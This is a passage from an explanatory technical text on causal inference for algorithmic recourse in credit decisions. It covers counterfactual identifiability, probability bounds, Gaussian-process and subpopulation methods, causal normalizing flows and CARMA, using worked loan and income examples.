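For the income example, they consider a subsidy. Income is measured relative to the lender's threshold, in units of the standard deviation of the less varied group. Refused people are on average 0.80 below the threshold in that group and 1.60 below it in the more varied group. The subsidy pays 1.5 to everyone in the more varied group who is more than 1.5 below the threshold. This reduces the average shortfall among all refused people in that group to about 0.92 and the gap between the groups from 0.80 to about 0.12. Among subsidies that pay just enough to bring someone at the eligibility cut-off up to the threshold, this one narrows the gap most and costs the most.

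The subsidy has the awkward side effect of moving some people ahead of others who started closer to the threshold. Someone who was 1.6 below is now only 0.1 below, while someone who was 1.4 below gets nothing and stays there. The subsidy doesn't directly get anyone approved, because the researchers chose the amounts so that every decision would stay the same. It reduces how much further recipients have to go to be approved.

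## Why data alone cannot guarantee that advice will work

An adviser who wants to predict the effect of a raise has to estimate the savings equation, because no lender's records contain it. More data or better experiments may not settle which equation is right, because two different equations can fit all possible data and still lead to opposite advice for the same person.

### Three levels of causal question

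Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches these levels with seeing, doing and imagining. Observational questions concern what one feature indicates about another. Interventional questions concern what would happen if someone set a feature to a new value. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened under a different action, given what actually happened.

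Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which the answers at the three levels are very different. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and doctors usually give a drug to patients with that symptom. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What share of treated patients survive? | 74% (untreated: 32%) |
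| Intervention | What share would survive if doctors treated everyone? | 25% (if they treated no one: 40%) |
| Counterfactual | What share of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug? | 2% |

The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly give it to people who were likely to survive anyway. A randomised trial would show that it does more harm than good. But a trial couldn't produce the 2%, which Bareinboim and colleagues calculated from their model's equations. No experiment can both give a person a treatment and withhold it from them, as Shpitser and Pearl (2012) point out in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*.

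Some counterfactual questions are easier to answer. Shpitser and Pearl note that when a treatment is yes-or-no, simple algebra is enough to find how untreated people would have done with it. In the drug example, 29% of patients get the drug and 74% of those survive, while a trial would show that 25% of all patients survive if everyone gets it. The other 71% must account for the rest of the survivors in the trial, so about 5% of them would survive with the drug. The algebra no longer works if we also take into account that a patient died, which lowers the answer from 5% to 2%.

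Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level don't determine the answers to questions at a higher level. Answering those questions also requires assumptions about how the data came about.

### Which level recourse belongs to

Plečko and colleagues write the usual recourse problem as a search for the cheapest action that satisfies

> P(approved after the action | the person's present features) ≥ a chosen threshold

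The adviser already knows the loan applicant's present features, including some that the action will change, such as the applicant's balance. Asking what the action would do for this applicant is therefore a counterfactual question, like asking whether a patient who died untreated would have survived with treatment.

Plečko and colleagues argue that an interventional question can't replace it, using an example with four yes-or-no features. V₁ and V₂ are coin flips, and the other two follow the rules

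> V₃ = 1 if V₁ = 1 and U₃ = 1
>
> V₄ = 1 if V₂ = 1 or U₄ = 1

where the background factors U₃ and U₄ are also coin flips. The lender approves anyone with at least three 1s. A refused applicant has four 0s, and the advice is to set V₁ and V₄ to 1.

V₂ will stay at 0, so the applicant needs V₃ to become 1, which depends on U₃. The adviser knows nothing about U₃, because V₃ had to be 0 as long as V₁ was 0. The advice therefore works with probability 1/2.

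The interventional question that Plečko and colleagues compare with this is

> P(approved | do(V₁ = 1, V₄ = 1), V₂ = 0, V₃ = 0)

and its answer is 0. The calculation is correct, but V₃ = 0 no longer describes the applicant's present situation. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues give, the intervention applies to the condition as well as to the outcome. The short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* likewise reads such a condition as something that we "subsequently observe". The question is therefore about people whose V₃ is still 0 after they have acted. Those are exactly the people for whom the advice failed, so none of them get approved.

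The fix is to condition only on features that the action can't affect, which here means V₂. Among people with V₂ = 0 who set V₁ and V₄ to 1, half have U₃ = 1 and get approved. The interventional probability of approval is then also 1/2, and an ordinary experiment could find it. The example is a good reason not to condition on a feature that the action affects, but it doesn't show that recourse needs counterfactuals.

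A better reason is that the old value of an affected feature often gives us information about the person. The loan applicant's balance shows that they have saved $2,500 more than average for their salary, and without that extra amount a $10,000 raise would not be enough. Ignoring the balance would avoid the counterfactual question but lose this information. To use it, the adviser has to know how a person's old balance relates to the balance they would have after a raise.

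### Two models that fit the same data

Another example from Plečko and colleagues shows why data can't settle this. It has a yes-or-no feature X, decided by a coin flip, and a second feature W that depends on X. The lender approves anyone whose W is at least 1. To make this concrete, suppose that X is 0 for people on a fixed salary and 1 for people on commission, and that W is income on a scale where salaried workers average 0. There are two candidate equations:

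> Steady model: W = X + U
>
> Reversing model: W = X + U if X = 0, and W = X − U if X = 1

In both models, the background factor U follows a normal distribution centered on zero. In the steady model, U could be diligence, which raises income in either kind of job. In the reversing model, U could be caution, which helps people on a salary but leads people on commission to make fewer sales.

| Income on a salary | On commission, steady model | On commission, reversing model |
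|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5, refused | 1.5, approved |
| 0.5 | 1.5, approved | 0.5, refused |
| 1.2 | 2.2, approved | −0.2, refused |

Someone with a salaried income of 0.5 has U = 0.5. If they move to commission, they will get the loan in the steady model but not in the reversing one.

Income records can't show which of the two models is correct. Salaried incomes equal U in both. Commission incomes are 1 + U in one and 1 − U in the other, but U follows a normal distribution around zero, which is symmetric, so both give the same bell curve around 1. Randomly assigning people to the two kinds of job would produce the same two bell curves, so it would not help either. In both models, half of the people on commission earn enough for the loan, but they are the people with positive U in the first model and those with negative U in the second.

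The uncertainty is about the applicant's income, so knowing the lender's rule exactly doesn't help. Observing the same people in both kinds of job would be informative, although their background factors might change between observations.

### What Proposition 2 rules out

Karimi and colleagues generalize this kind of example in Proposition 2 of their work on imperfect causal knowledge. They state that, in general, no amount or kind of data can guarantee that an action on a feature with descendants will work unless the adviser knows the true structural equations.

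The proof also uses two models that fit the same data. In both, a background factor is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. In certain circumstances, the first model sets a feature equal to this number, while the second sets it to K minus the number. Both rules make every value of the feature equally likely, so the models predict the same observations and experimental results. But for a person whose background factor is 0, the first model predicts that the feature would be 0 after a particular action, and the second predicts K.

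The exception is an action that changes only features with no descendants, such as the loan applicant's $5,000 deposit. The adviser still has to know that the balance has no descendants, which is a claim about the causal graph.

The proposition holds only "in general" because some actions on features with descendants are safe under any equation. If a bank balance can't be negative, a salary of $225,000 is enough by itself to get the loan. That advice is useless to someone earning $75,000, but it shows that a guarantee is sometimes possible. The proposition also concerns only certainty, and advice that works nine times out of ten may still be well worth having.

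Even an adviser who knows the true equations may not be able to predict the exact result of an action. For another person in the same example, the present features show only that the background factor is above 0, which isn't enough to determine the exact value after the action if K is more than 1. The minimal-intervention method avoids this problem by requiring invertible equations.

Karimi and colleagues write that checking the form of the equations would take counterfactual data, which is "by definition, never available". That is slightly too strong, because physical experiments can sometimes sample from a counterfactual distribution if the experimenter can change the information about a feature that reaches a later mechanism, without changing the feature itself. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) studies when this is possible. Such an experiment wouldn't help with the two income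 models, because the same person's income would have to be determined twice, once on a salary and once on commission.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Assuming additive noise rules out the reversing model. If the background factor is added to a function of the causes, moving to commission changes everyone's income by the same amount. This holds in the steady model, where everyone gains 1, but not in the reversing model, where the change is 1 − 2U and so differs from person to person. Under the assumption, the person at 0.5 would reach 1.5 and get the loan.

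A weaker assumption, which includes additive noise as a special case, is enough. In *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) prove that the data determine the counterfactual if a feature's background factor is independent of the feature's causes and increasing that factor always pushes the feature in the same direction.

The direction has to be the same for all values of the causes. The theorem's wording is a little unclear on this, but *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) states it explicitly. The reversing model fails this condition because a higher U raises income on a salary and lowers it on commission. It still meets the weaker requirement of invertibility, since anyone who knows a person's job type and income can work out U. Being able to recover U is therefore not enough to identify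 the right equations from data.

If the direction is always the same, people keep their rank, and the adviser can calculate the new value from the data alone:

> new value = F₁⁻¹(F₀(old value))

F₀ gives the share of salaried workers who earn no more than a given income, and F₁⁻¹ gives the commission income with the same share of workers at or below it. A salaried income of 0.5 is at the 69th percentile. The 69th percentile on commission is 1.5, as in the steady model. The reversing model would instead put the person at the 31st percentile on commission, which is 0.5.

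This formula also works in some cases where additive noise gives the wrong answer. Suppose W = 1 + 2U on commission, so that commission incomes are twice as spread out as salaried ones. The person at 0.5 would then earn 2, which is also the 69th percentile of commission incomes. An additive model would predict 1.5.

The adviser could notice the wider spread and reject additive noise, but data can't confirm that assumption, because the reversing model produces data that look exactly like additive noise. The rank assumption is even harder to check. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) explains that a closely related assumption restricts the counterfactuals a model can produce but not the observations it can fit. According to *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025), whether it is appropriate to assume that ranks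 stay the same depends on the context.

In *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) consider the assumption highly unrealistic because it treats everything unrecorded about a person as a single number. Cancer, for example, has many unrecorded causes, including genes, nutrition and lifestyle.

The objection applies to savings too. Another applicant might also earn $75,000 and have $25,000 in the bank, but save only 20% of their salary and have inherited $10,000. Their application would be identical to the original applicant's, but they would save only $2,000 of a $10,000 raise, so the lender would still refuse them. No rule based only on the recorded salary and balance can give the right prediction for both people.

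Hidden confounding is another obstacle because it makes the background factor depend on the causes. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that an answer may still be possible with an instrument, a variable that affects the cause and reaches the outcome only through it. For the effect of salary on savings, a change in a public-sector pay scale might serve as an instrument if it affects savings only through pay. Increasing the background factor must still always move the outcome in the same direction. More recent work, such as *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026), looks at models without that restriction.

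### Bounds instead of a single answer

An adviser who won't make these assumptions can calculate the range of answers that fit the data. Tian and Pearl (2013) do this for the probability of sufficiency in *Probabilities of Causation*. In the income example, this is the probability that a salaried person who was refused would have been approved if paid on commission.

Take 1,000 people. If all of them were on a salary, the lender would approve about 159 and refuse 841. If all of them were on commission, it would approve 500. At most 159 of those 500 would have been approved on a salary too, so at least 341 must come from the 841 refused. At most, all 500 do. The probability is therefore between 341/841 and 500/841, or about 0.41 and 0.59. In symbols, when there is no confounding,

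> (P(y | x) − P(y | x′)) / P(y′ | x′) ≤ probability of sufficiency ≤ P(y | x) / P(y′ | x′)

where x is commission, x′ is salary, y is approval and y′ is refusal. A negative lower limit counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1.

Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. The two income models illustrate this, because the steady model gives exactly 0.41 and the reversing model exactly 0.59. If we assume that moving to commission never causes anyone to lose approval, the answer is the lower limit, 0.41. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It differs from the rank assumption, which is about the direction of the background factor's effect, not the action's.

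The bounds are much less helpful when we know a person's income. For someone with an income of 0.5, the steady model gives a probability of 1 and the reversing model gives 0, so the data don't rule out any probability.

*Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) applied bounds to recourse. The method requires the causal graph and features with a limited number of values, but it allows hidden confounding and equations of any form. Because the features take limited values, each can respond to its causes in only finitely many ways. If one yes-or-no feature affects another, for example, there are four possible rules: always yes, always no, the same as the cause, or the opposite. The method searches over every distribution of these rules across the population that would reproduce the data,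 and finds the lowest and highest expected score for the person after an action.

The adviser could then recommend the easiest action whose lowest expected score is above 0.5. This guarantees success only on average, and von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest using the worst case instead if more caution is needed. In the income example, an adviser who knew only that someone was on a salary and had been refused would not recommend moving to commission, because the lowest expected score is 0.41. The number of rules also grows quickly, reaching 19,683 for a feature with three values and two three-valued causes.

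If every pair of features may share a hidden cause, the bounds are very weak. The data then show how many people have each combination of features, but place no limit on how people with this applicant's features would respond to a change. The lowest expected score is the classifier's score for the worst values that the affected features could take, which an adviser could work out without any data. The bounds become useful only when the adviser can rule out some of the confounding or has experimental results.

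Continuous features such as income are harder still. Melnychuk and colleagues prove that if at least two background factors affect a continuous outcome, the expected counterfactual value can lie anywhere in the range of observed outcomes, even if the equations are perfectly smooth. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) similarly notes that a single answer typically requires strong assumptions.

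To get a narrower range, Melnychuk and colleagues limit how non-linearly the background factors may combine. The analyst has to choose the limit. At the strictest setting, for the person at 0.5, their formula gives an expected commission income between about 0.38 and 1.62. The lender requires 1, so the adviser still can't tell whether moving to commission would get this person the loan.

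## Estimating effects when only the causal graph is known

An adviser may know that salary affects savings without knowing how much of a raise a particular applicant will save. Proposition 2 shows that no action can then be guaranteed to work, but in the same paper Karimi and colleagues proposed two ways to find one that probably will. One method estimates the equations and tracks the estimate's uncertainty. The other makes no assumptions about the equations and estimates how the action would turn out for people who resemble the applicant. Both require a correct causal graph and no hidden confounding.

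### An uncertain savings rate

Suppose the adviser's estimate of the loan applicant's savings rate is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the uncertainty follows a normal distribution. After a raise of r, with a savings rate of β, the applicant's score is

> 200,000 + r(1 + 5β)

A $10,000 raise brings this to $225,000 only if β is at least 0.3, so the raise has an even chance of working. An adviser who ignored the uncertainty and assumed β was 0.3 would recommend that raise.

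For a 95% chance of success, the raise has to be enough even if the savings rate is at the 5th percentile of the estimate, which is 0.3 − 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.218. Each dollar of raise then adds about $2.09 to the score, so the applicant needs a raise of about $12,000. If a $4 raise costs the same as a $1 deposit, as before, this raise costs as much as a $3,000 deposit, which is still less than the $5,000 deposit that works whatever the savings rate is.

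Karimi and colleagues build this kind of caution into the search with the condition

> E[h(xᴬ)] ≥ 0.5 + γ · SD[h(xᴬ)]

Here h is the classifier's score on a scale from 0 to 1, with approval at 0.5, and xᴬ is the person's features after the action, which are now uncertain. E is the expected value, SD is the standard deviation, and γ sets how cautious the advice should be. If the lender's rule gives only a 0 or a 1, the expected score is the probability of approval p, and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). For the loan applicant, the condition then works out as follows:

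| γ | Chance of approval required | Raise needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $10,000 |
| 1 | 85% | about $11,200 |
| 2 | 95% | about $11,900 |
| 2.5 | 96% | about $12,200 |

The condition is harder to interpret when the classifier gives graded scores. Suppose an action has a 40% chance of leading to a score of 0.95 and a 60% chance of leading to 0.25. The expected score is 0.53, which meets the condition at γ = 0, but the lender would probably refuse. A positive γ limits this risk. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the chance of approval is then at least γ²/(1 + γ²), or 80% at γ = 2. These chances are calculated from the adviser's model, so they are only as accurate as the model.

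### Gaussian-process models

People don't necessarily save a fixed share of their salary, so the adviser may be unsure of the equation's shape as well as its slope. Karimi and colleagues assume an additive noise model and describe each unknown function with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. They also assume that each background factor follows a normal distribution with variance σ². A formula called a kernel sets how similar the function's values should be at nearby inputs. Before it is fitted to data, the model allows a wide variety of curves. Fitting favours the curves that pass close to the observations. These curves lie close together at salaries that many people earn and spread out where there is little data, so a raise to an unusual salary has a less certain effect on savings.

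The calculation then has the same three steps as an ordinary structural counterfactual. In abduction, the analyst infers the background factors, which now have a range of possible values. Their average values are

> σ²(K + σ²I)⁻¹x

where x lists everyone's value of the feature, K holds the kernel's value for each pair of people, and I is the identity matrix. Roughly speaking, this is the part of each person's value that a smooth curve leaves unexplained. The analyst then sets the features the person acts on. For prediction, a computer draws values for the downstream features many times, in the order of the graph, and runs the classifier on each draw. The experiments used 100 draws per action.

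In the loan example, the background factor is 25,000 − 75,000β, which averages $2,500 with a standard deviation of $3,750. Most of this uncertainty cancels out when the adviser predicts the effect of a raise, because an applicant who saves a smaller share of their salary than the adviser thinks must have more savings from other sources. After a $10,000 raise, their balance would be 25,000 + 10,000β, which has a standard deviation of only $500.

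The paper's formula leaves out this cancellation. It adds the variance of the curve at the new salary to the variance of the background factor, which is right only if errors in the two are independent. Here that would give a standard deviation of about $5,700, and a 95% chance of approval would seem to require a raise of about $31,000. The mistake makes the advice more cautious, so some of the extra effort the method recommends may be unnecessary, but it matters little when there is enough data to estimate the curve accurately.

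The Gaussian-process method estimates the chance of success for the individual applicant, using what their records reveal about their background factors. But it accounts only for uncertainty about the curve, and assumes that background factors are normally distributed and added to the curve's value. In the reversing income model, where caution helps people on a salary and hurts people on commission, it could report a high chance of success for someone who is certain to fail.

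### Averaging over similar people

An action can only affect the features a person acts on and their descendants. The subpopulation method keeps everything else at the applicant's own values, and lets the descendants vary as they would among people who share those values and take the same action. Write θ for the new values of the features acted on, D for their descendants and N for the remaining features. The condition becomes

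> E[h(x_N, θ, X_D)] ≥ 0.5 + γ · SD[h(x_N, θ, X_D)], with X_D drawn from P(X_D | do(X_I = θ), x_N)

If there is no hidden confounding, observational data are enough to determine this distribution, which is the product of each descendant's distribution given its parents. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calculates effects this way when only a causal graph is available.

This differs from looking up people who already have the new values. Suppose savings affect a person's credit score, and the applicant gets a raise and also has the credit bureau fix an error in their score. People with high credit scores tend to have more savings, but fixing the error doesn't increase the applicant's savings. The method therefore predicts the applicant's savings from the new salary alone.

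The drawback is that the method ignores the old values of the descendants. The loan applicant's only other feature, savings, depends on salary, so the comparison group for a raise is everybody. The calculation leaves out the $2,500 they have saved beyond the average for their salary. Suppose the savings rate is known to be exactly 0.3, and background factors have a standard deviation of $2,500. This applicant needs a raise of $10,000 to be approved, but the subpopulation method requires $15,000 to give the group an even chance and about $23,200 to give it a 95% chance.

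Someone else with the same salary but only $20,000 in the bank would also be advised to get a $15,000 raise, although they need a $20,000 raise. The smaller raise is certain to fail if their background factor stays the same. The promised success rate applies to similar people as a group, and one person's chances may be much better or worse.

At γ = 0, the method can even recommend doing nothing. Suppose someone earns $91,000 but has only $20,000 saved, which gives a score of $191,000. People on that salary have $27,300 saved on average, which gives a score of $227,500. Setting the salary to its current value therefore satisfies the condition and requires no change, so the method recommends it.

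That advice makes sense if the person's savings are low because of a one-off medical bill and will recover before they reapply, but not if they are low because the person is supporting relatives and will continue to do so. Karimi and colleagues similarly recommend the individual calculation when background factors mostly describe the person, and the subpopulation one when the factors also include circumstances that may change between applications. An adviser can use different methods for different features in the same graph.

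To estimate the distributions, Karimi and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder for each feature. This is a neural network that computes a feature's value from the values of its parents and some random numbers. Drawing new random numbers gives a value for another member of the group. One could instead infer which random numbers fit the applicant and reuse them, but Karimi and colleagues call the results "pseudo-counterfactuals" because the numbers may not correspond to real background factors.

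### The 2020 results

Karimi and colleagues compared these methods with two that use a single best guess for each equation, one from linear regression and the other from kernel regression, which can fit curves. They used three simulated systems with three features each, and a simulated loan dataset with seven features, modelled on the German credit data. Because they had written the equations, they could check whether each action would have worked.

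Each entry below gives the share of actions that worked, followed by their average cost as a percentage of the features' ranges. The loan results are for a logistic regression classifier.

| Method | Linear equations | Curved, additive noise | Non-additive noise | Loan data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100%, 10.9 | 100%, 20.1 | 100%, 13.2 | 100%, 15.8 |
| Linear estimate | 100%, 11.0 | 54%, 20.6 | 98%, 14.0 | 19%, 15.4 |
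| Kernel estimate | 90%, 10.7 | 91%, 20.6 | 70%, 13.2 | 41%, 15.6 |
| Gaussian process | 100%, 12.2 | 100%, 21.9 | 95%, 13.4 | 100%, 18.0 |
| Subpopulation, true distributions | 90%, 11.9 | 97%, 26.3 | 100%, 13.5 | 93%, 22.0 |
| Subpopulation, autoencoder | 89%, 12.1 | 98%, 26.0 | 100%, 13.6 | 94%, 23.7 |

On the loan data, about four in five of the actions recommended using the linear estimate failed, although they required only slightly less effort on average than the easiest actions that work. An action chosen to require the least effort leaves no room for error, so even a small overestimate of the downstream changes makes it fail. With other classifiers, the single-guess methods succeeded 80% to 94% of the time.

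On the loan data, the Gaussian process's advice succeeded every time and took 14% more effort than the minimum. Advice from the subpopulation method with the autoencoder took 50% more effort than the minimum and still failed for 6% of people. The subpopulation method did worse mainly because it ignores what is particular to each person. Estimation error matters less, since the version with the true distributions did about as badly.

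Karimi and colleagues conclude that the subpopulation method is the right choice when noise isn't additive, since it succeeded in all 100 runs of that simulation. This is weak evidence, because the Gaussian process succeeded in 95 runs and the linear estimate, whose assumptions were just as wrong, succeeded in 98.

The comparison also favours the new methods, because they aimed for a score above the threshold while the single-guess methods aimed exactly at it. A linear estimate can have a safety margin too, if the method recommends a slightly larger change. The experiments are strong evidence for using some margin, but they don't show how much better it is to calculate the margin from the uncertainty in the equations than to pick a fixed one.

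### Learning all the equations together

If the analyst fits each equation separately, errors can build up along the graph. For example, if a degree raises salary and salary raises savings, an error in the predicted salary also makes the predicted savings wrong. A causal generative model instead uses a single neural network, trained on ordinary data and restricted by the causal graph, to estimate the effects of interventions.

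*VACA* (Sanchez-Martin, Rateike and Valera, 2021) uses a variational graph autoencoder. An encoder turns a person's features into hidden numbers, one per feature, and a decoder turns those numbers back into features. Information can pass between features only along the arrows of the causal graph. To estimate an action's effects, the method encodes the person's features, removes the arrows into the features the person acts on, and decodes the result.

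Each layer of the decoder carries information along one arrow of the graph. If education affects salary and salary affects savings, a decoder without a hidden layer would predict that a degree has no effect on savings. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues prove how many layers the decoder needs for a given graph. The hidden numbers stand in for background factors but need not match the real ones, so it is unclear how accurate the predictions for an individual are.

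A causal normalizing flow deals with this by using a network that runs in both directions without losing information. One direction turns features into background factors (abduction), and the other turns background factors into features (prediction). In a simple version described in *Learning Causal Normalizing Flows from Incomplete Data via Observed-Data Likelihood* (2026), each background factor is

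> uᵢ = μᵢ + exp(sᵢ) · xᵢ

where the network calculates μᵢ and sᵢ from the feature's parents. For the loan applicant's balance, if background factors again have a standard deviation of $2,500, a perfectly trained flow would give

> u = (balance − 0.3 × salary) / 2,500

The applicant's u is (25,000 − 22,500) / 2,500 = 1. Keeping u at 1 and raising the salary to $85,000 gives a balance of $28,000, as before. Because μ and s can both vary with salary, the network could also learn that high earners save a larger share, or that their savings vary more. Training adjusts the flow's weights to make the observed data as probable as possible.

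Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, showed that if a flow fits the data perfectly, it recovers the right background factors, apart from their scale. The result assumes that the background factors are independent and that each feature always rises with its own factor, much the same conditions as in the earlier theorem of Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues. Changing the scale does not affect a person's counterfactual, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the temperature.

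They also show that one can rewrite a very broad class of causal models in this form. The result is less general than it sounds, because the rewriting preserves the distribution of the data but not always the counterfactuals. The rewriting would turn the reversing income model into the steady one, so a flow would give the steady model's predictions whichever model was true.

A flow models an intervention on a feature by changing the feature's background factor to whatever value produces the desired result, rather than by replacing the feature's equation, as is usual. If the loan applicant deposits $5,000, the background factor for their balance goes from 1 to 3. Replacing the equation would have the same downstream effects. This method works only for values that are possible under the model, so a flow is of little help with an action that would take someone outside the range of the data.

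Whole-number features, such as a count of credit cards, need another workaround. Javaloy and colleagues add a random fraction to each count and treat the result as continuous, so a person's inferred background factor depends partly on that fraction. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) explains that features can also be treated as a block when the relations among them are unknown.

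In tests on three simulated systems, the typical error in the flow's counterfactuals was 0.13, 0.01 and 0.12, compared with 4.19, 0.82 and 1.50 for VACA. The flow also evaluated data at least 39 times faster. These systems had no hidden confounding, which Javaloy and colleagues warn could make the estimates wrong. A good fit does not rule out this error. In the earlier example of wealthy parents, a flow could reproduce the lender's data perfectly and still overstate the savings rate.

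### CARMA

Even with an accurate causal model, the methods so far have to search for an action separately for each person. *CARMA* (Majumdar and Valera, 2024) instead trains a neural network to predict a good action from a person's features. This can work because everyone faces the same classifier and the same causal model. The approach is called amortization because the bulk of the computation is done once, in training, and each new recommendation then takes almost none.

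CARMA first runs a pretrained causal flow on the person's features to get their background factors. A "mask network" uses these factors to give the probability that the person should act on each actionable feature. An "action network" then chooses the values for the selected features. The flow calculates the person's features after the action, including downstream changes, and the classifier scores them.

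Training adjusts both networks to reduce

> mask loss + cost of the action + λ · penalty for a score that is too low

The mask loss penalizes probabilities that move far from a starting value, normally 0.5. Training needs no examples of good actions, because the training loss measures how good an action is. Choosing whether to act on a feature is a yes-or-no decision, which has no gradient, so during training CARMA makes the choice at random and uses the underlying probability to compute the weight updates. The classifier and the causal model must both have gradients, so CARMA can't use decision trees directly.

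Majumdar and Valera tested CARMA on the simulated loan data, with four actionable features and 2,364 refused people who weren't in the training set. They compared it with a search that used the true equations and with DiCE-VAE, a fast method from Mahajan and colleagues, which they ran here without a causal model.

| | Search with true equations | CARMA | DiCE-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per person | 53.6 seconds | 1.17 milliseconds | 0.48 milliseconds |
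| Average cost | 6.25 | 6.69 | 13.32 |
| Average number of features acted on | 1.88 | 2.89 | 4 |
| Average score after the action | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Share of recommended actions that work under the true equations | 100% | 99.95% | not reported |

At these speeds, advising all 2,364 people would take about 35 hours with the search and under three seconds with CARMA, not counting training. On six smaller simulated datasets, CARMA took about a millisecond per person and at least 99.7% of its actions worked. On two of them, its actions had a lower average cost than those found by the search with the true equations, so the search must have missed the lowest-cost actions.

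CARMA's success rate is high partly because its actions take people well past the threshold of 0.5, so they can still succeed if the flow is somewhat wrong. When Majumdar and Valera used VACA in place of the flow, the actions required more effort and took nearly twice as long to calculate, but about 99% of them still worked. Success rates on this dataset are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the causal model is.

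The 7% difference in cost may also understate the extra effort for the person. CARMA asks people to change about one more feature on average. Its cost formula squares each change, so it assigns a lower cost to several small changes than to one large one, but starting a second or third task is often a burden in itself. Some of the changes are also pointless, since CARMA often recommended changing education by an amount close to zero.

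People's preferences can help with this. In one test, Majumdar and Valera treated education as three times as hard to change as savings, and loan amount and income as twice as hard, and lowered the starting probabilities of these harder features. The average number of features in a recommendation fell from 2.89 to 2.26. The share of recommendations that included education fell from 42% to 11%, while the share that included savings rose from 37% to 50%. The test used the same weights for everyone, so they would not suit someone who finds it easier to study than to save.

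### Work since CARMA

iCARMA, the version in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, adds the personal constraints described earlier. It judges plausibility with the causal flow, which can also estimate how common a profile is. With three or four actionable features, a trained iCARMA model took about ten minutes to advise the whole test population, compared with over two hours for a grid search. That is a much smaller advantage than CARMA had shown in 2024.

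iCARMA's 88% success rate on real credit applicants has the same weakness as the 2020 German credit results, because the flow that helped to choose the actions also predicted their effects.

Other researchers have trained networks to give fast recommendations without a causal model. In *From Search To Sampling*, Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi (2025) trained a generative model that can produce improved profiles without a search. They trained it to balance the effort a change requires, the plausibility of the new profile and its chance of getting the desired decision. As with other counterfactual explanations, the person still has to work out which actions would lead to the new profile.

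*Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) finds that a generative model can lead to very poor decisions on causal tasks if the measure of fit used in training ignores the causal graph. The paper proposes a flow trained with a measure that accounts for the graph, and proves that such flows can approximate structural causal models as closely as desired. The 2026 work on incomplete data trains flows on records with missing entries, which would be useful to a lender whose application forms are often incomplete.

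Recent work has also made progress on hidden confounding, although not yet for recourse. *Flow IV* (2025) allows the background factors of a cause and its effect to depend on each other, and uses an instrument, such as the public-sector pay scale mentioned earlier, to separate the causal effect from the confounding. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) needs no instrument. The analyst trains a flow under an assumed strength of confounding, then repeats this for other strengths to see how the estimated effect changes. An adviser could use this to check whether raises would still increase savings enough if family wealth explained part of the pattern, but the method estimates the average effect across the population, not the effect on one applicant.

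## Choosing an action when the causal graph is uncertain

All the methods in the previous section start from a correct causal graph, which an adviser may not have. For example, people with more savings tend to have less debt. That could be because savings help people pay off debt, or because debt payments leave them less to save. Both explanations fit a lender's records, but if a relative gives an applicant money to put in the bank, the applicant's debt would fall only if the first explanation is correct.

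### Why several graphs fit the same data

Suppose a score adds two features, A and B. Both are standardised, so each averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. They follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6. Two causal models fit:

> A causes B: B = 0.6 × A + background factor
>
> B causes A: A = 0.6 × B + background factor

If the background factor has a variance of 0.64 in each equation, the two models produce the same data. But if A causes B, raising A by 1 also raises B by 0.6, which adds 1.6 to the score, whereas if B causes A, B stays the same and the score rises by only 1.

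Suppose a refused person needs another 1.6 points.

| Action | Points added if A causes B | Points added if B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| Raise A by 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Raise B by 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Raise A by 1.6 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| Set both A and B 0.8 higher | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Suppose changing either feature by one unit takes 1 unit of effort. An adviser who knows the direction of the arrow between the features can find an action that takes 1 unit of effort, but that action fails if the arrow points the other way. The action that works in both cases with the least effort takes 1.6 units, so not knowing the direction adds 60% to the effort. Setting both features works in either case because it cuts any arrow between them.

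If the score depends on B alone, raising A by 1 adds 0.6 to the score when A causes B and nothing when B causes A.

An experiment could show whether A causes B, although no experiment could distinguish the steady and reversing income models. If researchers raised A for randomly chosen people and B went up too, A would have to be a cause of B. But a lender can't usually assign people salaries or debts at random.

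With three or more features, data can rule out some graphs. If education affects salary and salary affects savings, education and savings are unrelated among people on the same salary. The same is true if both arrows point the other way, or if salary affects both education and savings. But if education and savings both affect salary, they are unrelated in the whole population but related among people on the same salary.

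A Markov equivalence class is a set of causal graphs that imply the same independences of this kind. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they connect the same pairs of features and have the same v-structures. A v-structure occurs when two arrows point to the same feature and no arrow connects the two features they come from. The three graphs for education, salary and savings that fit the data have no v-structures, while the graph that doesn't fit has one at salary. Researchers draw a class as a single diagram, called a CPDAG, with arrows where all the graphs agree on the direction and plain lines where they don't.

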